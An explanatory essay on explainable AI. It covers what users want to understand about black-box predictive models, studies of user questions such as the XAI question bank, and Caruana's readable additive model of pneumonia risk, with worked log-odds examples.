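# What users ask to understand about black-box predictive models, and why

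## Black-box models and the three demands made of them

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that takes known facts about a case and estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will survive an infection. Hospitals, banks and courts use such models, but the people using them often cannot follow how the model gets from input to output. A model like this is called a black box. Researchers in explainable AI, also known as interpretable machine learning, try to make these models understandable.

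What counts as understanding a black-box model depends on who wants to understand it and why. Some users want to see how the model works internally, some want the reasons for a particular output, and some want to change a part of the model that conflicts with their knowledge of their field. A tool that meets one of these demands may not help with the other two.

### How a model becomes a black box

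*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a predictive model as a function from features to a label. Features are the inputs, such as age or income, and the label is the output, such as "will repay". To train a model, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes and runs a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those outcomes. The developer then tests the model on a separate set of cases and counts how often it is right. Nobody has to understand the model to do any of this. Lipton observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the usual scores require only the predictions and the true outcomes, so people who also ask for an interpretation presumably care about something the scores don't measure.

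A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of secrecy from the 2018 California wildfires. Google was showing air-quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google had replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's index with these estimates. They rated the air ideal for outdoor activity while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not check what had gone wrong because the model was proprietary.

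Neural networks are the standard example of models that are black boxes because of their complexity. A network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, using weights set during training. Publishing the millions of weights in a large network would not make it readable, as publishing a secret formula might. One research team found that its network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and described the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs.

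A glass-box model, the opposite of a black box, is one that people can read from start to finish. Rudin gives a complete example, which predicts whether someone leaving jail will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A learning algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors, and US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. It seems to be a black box only because its formula is secret, as its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company released it.

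A list of rules is not necessarily a glass box. Lipton points out that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

### What people ask for

A judge who reads a COMPAS score needs a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about this omission, which they would see if they could read the formula.

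A person whose loan application has failed usually wants to know why the model gave this output for her, not how it treats the bank's other customers. This is called a local explanation, and in some places the law gives her a claim to one. It often comes as a feature attribution, which gives each feature, such as her income or her debts, a share of the credit for the output. It can also come as a counterfactual explanation, which names one change to the input that would have changed the output. Rudin's example is "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified." Other changes might also have been enough, and the applicant might find them easier.

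The demand to be able to change the model comes mostly from domain experts, such as physicians or loan officers, who know their field but may not know any machine learning. A physician who discovers that a pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk will want to remove that part of the model. Changing part of a trained model by hand, instead of retraining it, is called model editing.

### Log-odds, and one patient's score

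Many risk models add up a positive or negative contribution from each feature, and the total gives the risk. Probabilities are awkward to add because they cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so these models add on the log-odds scale instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and log-odds of about −2.2.

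| Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −2.2 | 10% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |
| +2 | 88% |
| +3 | 95% |

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The effect of adding 1 to the log-odds depends on the starting probability. It takes a patient from 50% to 73%, but takes another from 95% only to 98%. Simple point scores can use the same arithmetic without showing it. In a re-arrest score that Rudin reproduces, a total of 1 point means a risk of 50%, 2 points mean 73.1% and 3 points mean 88.1%, so the log-odds are the points minus one.

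A hypothetical hospital model estimates the risk of death from an infection. It starts every patient at a score of −2.2. For an 81-year-old woman, it adds 0.9 for her age and 1.1 for low blood pressure, then subtracts 0.8 because her record contains no lactate test, a blood test that doctors tend to order when they suspect serious illness. Her total is −1.0, which corresponds to a 27% risk of death.

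Her physician now has the reasons for this output but does not yet know how the model works inside. "Low blood pressure, +1.1" does not show at what pressure the contribution begins or how steeply it rises. To learn that, the physician needs the shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. An additive model has one such curve per feature, and together the curves describe the whole model, apart from any terms for pairs of features, which some versions include.

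Being able to read the curves doesn't let the physician change them. Suppose the test is missing because the laboratory was closed that night, so its absence is unrelated to how ill the patient is. The physician can see the mistake but may be unable to correct it, if the hospital bought the software with the model locked. With an editing tool, she could set the −0.8 to zero, and the predicted risk would be 45%. A user can also control a model's outputs without understanding them, as with a dial that raised every patient's score by half a point but didn't show how the model had calculated it.

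### Explanations made afterwards

In the hospital example, the reasons are the terms of the sum. A complicated black box has no such terms, so someone has to compute a post hoc explanation, using a separate method after training that doesn't change the model. The explanation may be global, as when a researcher trains a small decision tree to imitate a neural network on all inputs, or local, as when the imitation only has to be accurate for cases similar to one patient's.

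Guidotti and colleagues describe the usual check on an imitation, which is to count how often its outputs agree with those of the black box. Faithfulness asks for more: that the explanation match what the model actually computes. The two can come apart. Rudin argues that they did when ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its features, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that never sees it. (ProPublica also reported that black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk scores about twice as often as white ones. That finding concerns the outputs and does not depend on the disputed inference.)

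Rudin goes further and holds that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model and make the original unnecessary. This is a good argument against explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but a weaker one against local explanations, which can still be correct about the part they cover. Lipton sees some value in explaining after the fact because it does not reduce predictive accuracy, and a doctor may learn something from a list of similar past tumours even if the list does not show how the model works. He also warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. The practical danger is over-reliance, or following a model's output when it is wrong.

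Images are also hard to explain because their features are pixels, and radiologists don't reason in pixels. A common post hoc method, the saliency map, highlights the regions that most influence the output. Rudin shows that the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look nearly the same for one photograph of a dog. The maps show which regions the network uses, but not how it uses them. Some researchers therefore build explanations from concepts, which are properties that domain experts have a name for, such as a bone spur on an X-ray.

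### From programs with rules to models without them

Users made these demands before today's black-box models existed. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that works from rules supplied by human specialists), to advise physicians on bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues quote a typical rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, roughly: if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Since the program consisted largely of such rules, it could explain itself by printing them in English. When it requested a fact, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that required the fact, then type WHY again to see what that rule was for. Typing HOW showed the evidence for a conclusion, which was sometimes the physician's own earlier answer.

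MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, the team took it more seriously because of a 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked at MIT on a program for diagnosing kidney failure. Gorry wanted a program to give the reasons for its actions in terms a physician could understand, to let users find out what it knew, and to lay out its steps for the expert "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary". His essay contains all three demands, although it was about software that had learned nothing from data. TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, addressed correction, and *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) treats explanation as a prerequisite for it, because experts must first discover what the program already knows.

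In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, so it was among the requirements they thought unimportant. The sample leaned towards physicians curious about computers, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the physicians were mostly rating software they had never used.

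MYCIN's explanations were faithful, in that the program printed the rules it used, but it had no record of why a rule was medically true. A student who did not already know the medicine got little from the explanations.

Nobody writes the rules of a model that learns from data, so there may be none to print. On images and text, neural networks are far more accurate than any model people can read. Researchers dispute whether opaque models are more accurate elsewhere. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tables of meaningful features such as age and income. She reports that on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and that improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

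### A word with several meanings

"Interpretability" is the usual name for what all these people want, but researchers have long objected that the word has several meanings. Lipton found that papers used it to mean that a person can work through the whole model by hand, that each part of the model makes sense, that the training procedure is known to behave predictably, or that the model can be explained afterwards. A linear model with thousands of features is interpretable in some of these senses but not in others.

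Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise saw little consensus on what interpretability meant or how to measure it. They argued that people ask for explanations when the problem statement is incomplete because nobody has managed to write something they care about, such as safety or fairness, into the model's objective. On that view, a well-tested postal-code reader needs no explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that there is still no universal consensus on exact definitions.

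One response is to keep refining the definition, though Rudin doubts that a general one can exist, since what makes a model readable differs from field to field. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that researchers constantly justify their methods by what doctors will or will not accept, but few have asked a doctor. Similarly, the most direct test that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose is to give the explanation to the people who do the job, on the real task, and see whether they do it better.

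## Business software: an inventory of the questions users ask

Software designers hear many of the questions that users ask about predictive models, because they find out what users need and work with developers to provide it. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, whose products included tools for managing supply chains, reading medical images and supporting clinical decisions. They used these interviews and existing research to compile the XAI (explainable AI) question bank, a list of questions that users might ask about a model. Other researchers have since tested the list and added to it.

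### Nine kinds of question

The researchers drafted the list before they met the designers. They took existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about a system's data, output and performance. This gave them nine kinds of question. One of the designers worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, so the examples below use an imaginary shop manager whose software predicts that a pair of boot-cut jeans won't sell.

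| Kind | What the manager might ask | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What sales records did the model learn from, and how many? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What does the prediction cover, and how should I use it? | A description of the output and its scope |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong, and in what way? | Test results |
| How | What does the model go by in general? | A ranking of features, or a small decision tree or set of rules that imitates the model |
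| Why | Why does it predict that these jeans won't sell? | A feature attribution, or similar items with the same prediction |
| Why not | Why didn't it predict that they would sell? | A counterfactual explanation, or a nearly identical item with the opposite prediction |
| What if | Would a skinny cut make a difference? | A display of how the prediction moves as one feature changes |
| How to be that | What is the least I would have to change to get a prediction of "will sell"? | A counterfactual explanation |
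| How to still be this | How much could I change and still get the same prediction? | A rule that guarantees the prediction for every item that fits it |

Developers can answer the questions about input, output and performance by documenting the system. Answering the other six requires a method that examines the model itself. Some methods can be used for several of these questions. For example, a decision tree that imitates the whole model can be used to answer how, why, why not and what if, but the imitation may fail for the item the manager is asking about.

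### What the designers had heard

Each designer chose a product and listed the questions its users asked. The interviewer then showed the designer cards with the prototype questions and asked whether users had raised them or might. There were only six cards because one combined "why" and "why not" and another combined the three questions about changed inputs.

The researchers counted 170 user questions in the 607 transcript passages about explainability. The nine kinds of question covered 124 of these. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 because they made sense only for one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. In the remaining 24, users asked how the system would change over time, how they could change it themselves, why the model used a certain feature at all, what a technical term meant, and how other people had fared with the system.

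The wish to change the system is the demand for control that Gorry described in 1973. It was missing from the cards because the researchers had built most of them from methods that only explain a model. One designer described users who wanted to see why the software had placed their project at a certain stage and then tell it that they were in "Phase 2".

Designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions highest, and users of every product had asked about particular outputs, usually when one surprised them. Several designers complained that the available methods answered only the "why". For example, highlighting the keywords behind a prediction doesn't show a user why the software missed the answer she expected. The designer of the inventory tool had the same problem with LIME, a widely used method for computing feature attributions, which could attribute poor sales to the boot cut but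 could not show whether a skinny cut would sell better.

Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. The designers doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure, and they expected the model to perform differently on a customer's data than in tests. Users wanted to know whether the model was good enough for a particular job. That can depend on the type of mistake. For example, doctors who fear missing a tumour will accept many false alarms.

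Only three of the users' questions were about changed inputs. This doesn't show that users have little use for the answers, because few commercial products offered them at the time and people may not ask for something they have never seen. When the designers saw the cards, some thought of uses, such as letting supply-chain managers try different scenarios and see the effect on cost.

### What the answers are for

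A supply-chain manager whose software predicts a late delivery wants to know why because, in a designer's words, "the reason is going to determine what their next action is". If the cause is the weather, nothing the manager does will help, but if it is something small, a quick phone call may shorten the delay.

Liao and colleagues found several purposes behind the questions. The first was to gather evidence for a decision. Users of a medical imaging system wanted to learn where it failed so that they would know when to trust it. Clinicians wanted to see how a program extracted information from their notes so that they could write notes it would process correctly. Analysts and people who trained models wanted to find and correct errors. Apart from these user purposes, the designers spoke of their own ethical duty to explain systems that could harm people.

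The user's purpose affects what kind of answer is useful. Analysts of natural resources already reasoned by analogy, so similar past cases helped them more than a list of features would. Doctors using one decision-support tool disliked being told how it had reached a recommendation, since they already knew how to choose treatments. Its designer had more success with an interface that, as a doctor would, found a published paper, checked that it matched the patient, and showed its findings on the treatment.

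Explanations also had drawbacks. Doctors did not want anything to interrupt their work, and some users turned against a product after seeing a rationale that looked wrong or out of date.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate, on a five-point scale, how much 12 qualities of an explanation mattered for different purposes. Faithfulness had the highest overall average, at 4.31, and scored 4.66 for auditing a model. For finding out what a system can and can't do, it scored 4.10, slightly below ease of understanding, at 4.24.

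The researchers conclude that users may accept a less faithful explanation for some purposes. The ratings support this only weakly, because the gap is small and the respondents were judging imagined situations. Someone who learns a system's limits from an inaccurate explanation may also learn the wrong ones. A firmer result is that both groups gave high ratings, for every purpose, to explanations that state their own limitations and show how uncertain the model is, though few methods do either. The online workers valued explanations tailored to them more than the experts did, with average ratings of 3.88 and 3.14.

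### Who asks, and when

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. They sorted the people involved with a model into three roles. Builders design, train and install it. Breakers are domain experts, product managers or auditors from outside machine learning who look for faults in it. Consumers use its output, often within the same company. One person can have more than one role.

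Before there is a model, builders ask business analysts which variables should matter. In banks, they may also work with the auditors to document what each feature means and why using it is legal. Once there is a prototype, builders and breakers try it on cases where they know what should happen, compare it with other versions, and rank its features. One consultant found the top features obvious and learned more from the fifth and sixth, which were sometimes new to the business and things it could change. Many builders had tried attribution methods at this stage but felt uneasy about them, partly because LIME's results could vary from run to run.

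After the model goes into use, consumers ask most of the questions. Physicians want reasons when they disagree with a prediction. At one bank, sales staff were often more eager than customers to know why the model had refused a loan, because they hoped to turn the refusal into an approval. Builders have questions at this stage too, since a strange output may come from a fault in the data feeding the model, and they have to find which part of the system caused it.

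Explanations also helped colleagues to trust each other. A practitioner at a transport company said, "Interpretability is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". Another, who had spent years building models for large companies, gave auditors and lawyers plots and other material that they could use to defend his work to their own superiors. As they came to trust him, they allowed him more freedom in the kinds of model he used, but their trust is not evidence that the models were sound. A user-experience researcher in the same study warned that people tend to trust a model because everyone around them does, and then build further models on top of it.

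Seventeen of the 22 practitioners were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of what the study reports about breakers and consumers comes from the people who built models for them.

The three roles also group together people with different needs. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out that a doctor and a patient are both consumers of a diagnostic model but need different explanations. They propose describing what a person knows separately from what she wants. Her knowledge may be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from life), and it may concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. For example, a loan applicant who knows nothing about statistics may know a great deal about how banks have treated her neighbourhood.

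On the side of needs, Suresh and colleagues name two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, and seven nearer objectives:

- to debug or improve the model
- to check that it complies with rules
- to decide how to act on its output
- to justify such an action to others
- to find out how it uses one's own data
- to learn about the field
- to contest a decision

People pursue these objectives through five tasks: judging whether one prediction is reliable, detecting mistakes or discrimination, seeing what information the model uses, seeing how each factor affects the output, and learning the model's general strengths and weaknesses. One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for example, helps both a regulator checking compliance and an applicant contesting a refusal. No objective is limited to one profession. A patient with no technical training may be the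 first to notice an error that the developers need to fix.

The researchers drew on legal scholarship as well as computer science, so their scheme includes the needs to contest a decision and to find out how a model uses one's data. They tried the scheme on 58 papers and found that it could describe the people and needs in them. It is therefore a good checklist, but designers can't use it to learn which needs are common.

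### Finding out what users need

The question bank is based on second-hand evidence. Designers reported what users asked, and may have forgotten some questions or mainly passed on those their products could answer. The designers also all worked for one company.

In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues asked 12 art historians to think aloud for about 25 minutes while searching museum collections with imgs.ai, a program that finds images similar to ones the user selects. The historians worked on their own research topics, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. The researchers then compared what the historians said with the 49 questions in the bank.

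The researchers found 11 questions to add. The historians wondered which museum a picture came from, how many pictures the program could recommend, and why it showed certain pictures before they had searched for anything. They wanted to know whether it was learning from them and who had made it. The historians were also unsure what some of the buttons did, so the researchers added a category for the user interface.

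In this program, a question about a button can count as a question about the model. Users could choose how the software measured similarity between images, so they had to understand something about the model to understand the controls. Sipos and colleagues also argue that a need for explanation is real even if no one has a method to meet it.

When they tried to use the bank, its wording made it hard to separate "How does the system make predictions?" from "What is the system's overall logic?", and they often matched both to the same remark. Counts of how often users ask each kind of question therefore depend partly on who sorts the remarks.

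*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that earlier research found with asking people directly what they want explained. People are poor at predicting what they would want in an imagined situation, and they tend to say yes to any explanation offered because they don't see its possible drawbacks. Researchers have tried using biometric signals instead to detect when a user needs an explanation, but so far the signals are unreliable.

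Obaidi and colleagues also describe an industrial case study that compared ways of asking people about their needs. Interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys collected more needs in total but with more repetition. Participants named more needs, and more varied ones, when they spoke freely before seeing a list of categories. The IBM interviews followed the same order, and the cards probably prompted questions that the designers would otherwise have missed, but may also have prompted some that no user would ask.

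People who build products may find it hard even to write requirements for explanations. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and researchers at the manufacturer Daimler Truck to draft requirements for explaining a driver-assistance feature. The participants used interviews, brainstorming or an analysis of the driver's tasks, and struggled with all three methods because they did not agree on what an explanation was. Those who brainstormed mostly discussed familiar properties of the system instead of explanations. The participants' requirements were too vague for them to say later how to test whether an explanation was adequate. These are early results from a small group, and no drivers took part.

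Giving people something specific to react to seems to help them identify what they want explained. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* by Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027), 13 employees of an energy company read step-by-step descriptions of tasks in two programs and noted where they wanted an explanation. They produced 153 needs, of which 67 concerned the software's behaviour, 52 how to operate it, 23 unfamiliar terms and other background knowledge, and 10 privacy and security. Only one concerned the look of the interface, perhaps because the participants were reading about the programs instead of using them. About two thirds of the needs came from a program for designing electrical grids that the company had recently introduced, and the rest from Microsoft Teams, which the staff used every day. The study was about software in general, so its figures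 are weak evidence of how often people question a predictive model. A team can use the method before there is a product to test.

### Whether the methods answer only one question

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, argue that a long list of user questions makes explanation methods look more capable than they are. They imagine a curious user, Alice, whose spam filter has rejected an email, and give her seven questions. They then discard six of these as questions that the methods don't answer, or answer only in passing:

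- What distinguishes spam from normal email is a question about the world, and the methods explain models.
- Why the filter rejected this email, and how it works, depend on how its developers trained it, which the methods ignore.
- Whether it works like her old filter, or as she would judge the email herself, has an obvious answer, since a complex model almost never matches another one or a person.
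- What separates the two groups in the training data is a question for ordinary statistics, or reduces to the one question left.

Users of a spam filter ask how it tells spam from other mail. The general form of this question is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. This is difficult for two reasons. The first is approximation, because a simpler function usually matches the model less well. The second is translation. If a filter relies on a number computed from the whole email, somebody has to find out whether that number corresponds to anything people can name, such as the presence of the word "money", or to nothing they can name at all.

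The argument is right about questions of input, output and performance, which developers answer with documentation, but it is less convincing about "why" questions. A user who asks why the filter rejected an email usually wants to know what in the email led to the rejection, not how the developers trained the filter. An attribution is at least an attempt to answer that question.

Renftle and colleagues also count attributions and counterfactual explanations as approximations, because these describe the model near one input. This doesn't fit "what if" questions. To find out what the filter would do if the email did not mention money, Alice can delete the word and run the filter again. This gives her an exact answer without a simpler function. She can check a counterfactual explanation the same way.

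The distinction between the model and the world is a more serious problem for the people in these studies. The supply-chain manager wants to know why the delivery will be late, but an explanation method can show only why the model predicts that it will be. A physician in the study by Hong and colleagues at first hesitated to show explanations to medical staff, who might mistake a symptom that raised the predicted risk for a cause of the illness. He changed his mind because he expected clinicians to know that correcting a patient's heart rate does not cure the underlying disease. A supply-chain manager may have no such training. An attribution might give the weather as the main reason for the prediction when the delay has a different cause, which the manager could fix with a phone call.

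## Pneumonia risk: a model that doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. They hoped to help doctors decide which patients needed hospital care and which could safely recover at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the team chose not to try them on patients because nobody could check what the networks had learned. Twenty years later, team member Rich Caruana used some of the same records to train a model that people could read, and it was about as accurate.

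### Why the team rejected its best model

Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, according to Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. But sending the wrong patient home could be fatal, so the doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled "low risk". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, write that the ideal model would be simple enough for a physician to work out on a piece of paper.

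The larger of the project's two datasets covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of them died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients, tested them on the other 4,352, and found that they performed similarly. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

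The other dataset covered 2,287 patients, including some who had stayed at home. On it, the networks did much better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature one weight and adds up the results on the log-odds scale. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the larger dataset, the networks led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

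Part of the networks' success came from information that doctors don't have when a patient is admitted. Hospital records show which patients came to serious harm, but not how close the others came to it. Length of stay gives a hint, since sicker patients tend to stay longer. The researchers trained the networks to predict length of stay, complications and other later events alongside the main outcome, so that learning one task could help with another. *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* (Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, 1995) reports that combining this method with one that trained the networks to rank patients by risk improved accuracy by 10 to 50%.

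The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules. One rule classified patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood as low risk, which is what a doctor would expect. Another classified pneumonia patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die than other patients.

The asthma rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. But the rule was dangerous as advice about whom to send home, because asthmatics who did not get that treatment were at much higher risk. Cooper and his colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which was wrong for asthmatics. The researchers could not test this assumption with the larger dataset, because it contained no patients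 treated at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital could have tested it, but would have been unethical.

If the rule learner had found this pattern, the networks had almost certainly found it too. The team knew several ways to correct them, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data or removing the asthma feature. But the researchers worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The team therefore went ahead with logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but had stored it in a weight that anyone could see and change.

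This account comes from the 2015 paper, and the 1995 paper on the rule learner does not print the asthma rule. The 1997 study supports the general reasoning. It describes the "black-box nature" of neural networks as a weakness because people could not easily inspect what a network had learned or add medical knowledge that was missing from the data. The rule-based models were also long, with between 90 and 427 rules each, but a doctor could notice one odd rule without following the whole model.

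### A sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It calculates a patient's risk of death, *p*, with this formula:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The left side is the log-odds of death. On the right, β₀ is the starting score that every patient receives. Each *x*ⱼ is the value of one feature, such as the patient's age, and *f*ⱼ is the shape function that turns this value into a contribution. The last sum adds contributions that depend on two features together.

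Logistic regression is the special case in which there are no pairs and every shape function is a straight line. A straight line for age would add the same amount of risk between 30 and 40 as between 70 and 80. The additive model can fit a curve to the data instead, so the amount can differ between those decades.

The model learns its curves by boosting, which means building up a prediction from many small corrections. *InterpretML* by Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) is a free software package with a widely used version of this kind of model, the Explainable Boosting Machine. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) describes how it trains:

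1. Every curve starts flat, so all patients have the same predicted risk.
2. The algorithm compares the predictions with what happened to the patients and fits a small decision tree to the errors, using only one feature. If the feature is age, the tree might find that the model underestimates the risk for patients over 67.
3. It adds a small fraction of this correction to the curve for age.
4. It works out the new errors, does the same for the next feature, and keeps going round all the features until the predictions stop improving.

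Each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees for age add up to one curve for age. The corrections are so small that the order of the features makes no difference. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results. The error bars are wide where the 100 versions of a curve differed.

After fitting the single curves, the algorithm ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features by how well they account for the remaining errors. It then adds different numbers of the top pairs and checks the predictions on patients it has set aside. For pneumonia it kept 10 pairs, for a total of 56 terms. A reader can view each pair as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the contribution of every combination of the two values. The map for age and cancer shows why pairs can matter. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those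 with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because they have had the disease since childhood.

Adding 0.5 to the whole age curve and subtracting 0.5 from the whole temperature curve would not change any prediction, but it would make age look more dangerous and fever less so. To prevent this, the researchers shift each curve up or down until its average over the training patients is zero, then adjust β₀ so that the average predicted risk matches the actual death rate. A contribution above zero then always means more risk than average for that feature. Deleting a centred curve also leaves the patients' average log-odds unchanged, although their average probability may move slightly.

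### What the curves revealed

Caruana and colleagues used the larger pneumonia dataset, with the same split into training and test patients as in the 1990s. They also tried the model on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and two black-box models (a random forest and LogitBoost), each made of many decision trees.

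| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the networks from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model. The differences are small, but they suggest that using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these two tasks.

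The additive model outperformed logistic regression partly because it could fit curves. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided measurements into ranges for logistic regression, with age bands such as 18–39, 40–54 and 55–63. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. It jumps slightly at 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement explained the first jump, and whether the second arose because doctors treated patients over 85 differently. They could not tell from the model, which might have fitted noise at 86, where the error bars are wide.

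The curve for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120, which led the researchers to check the data. They found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

The model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but a doctor could now delete that term or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s team had rightly feared that there were other errors like the asthma one, but it missed these two even though it had readable models of its own. A readable model helps only if someone looks at the right part of it and knows enough medicine to find it strange.

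### One patient's risk, from 4,456 terms

The readmission model was much larger. It used 3,956 features, including test results, past visits and summaries of doctors' notes, from the records of 195,901 patients, and had 4,456 terms. Nobody would read a graph for every term, so Caruana and colleagues took individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each raised that patient's risk.

In these records, 8.91% of patients returned within 30 days. For one patient, whom the paper calls Patient 2, the model predicted a probability of 92.64%. The six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the last hospital stay:

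| Drug | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Prednisone, a steroid that suppresses the immune system | 0.3334 |
| Etoposide, a cancer drug | 0.3144 |
| Mesna, given with chemotherapy | 0.2536 |
| Doxorubicin, a cancer drug | 0.2451 |
| Dexamethasone, another steroid | 0.2102 |
| Ondansetron, for nausea from chemotherapy | 0.1830 |
| Total | 1.54 |

A doctor would recognise someone having aggressive treatment for a cancer that may not be responding. The model shows that patients who receive large doses of the drugs tend to return to hospital, but not that the drugs are the cause, so the doctor has to supply the reason.

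The list accounts for less of the prediction than it seems to. Its six drugs add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.54, or about 4.7. (The paper says that they triple the odds, which would take only 1.1.) This raises the probability from the base rate of 8.91% to about 31%. To reach 92.64%, the log-odds have to rise from −2.32 to 2.53, or by about 4.86. The six drugs therefore supply less than a third of the increase in log-odds, and the rest comes from terms that the list leaves out.

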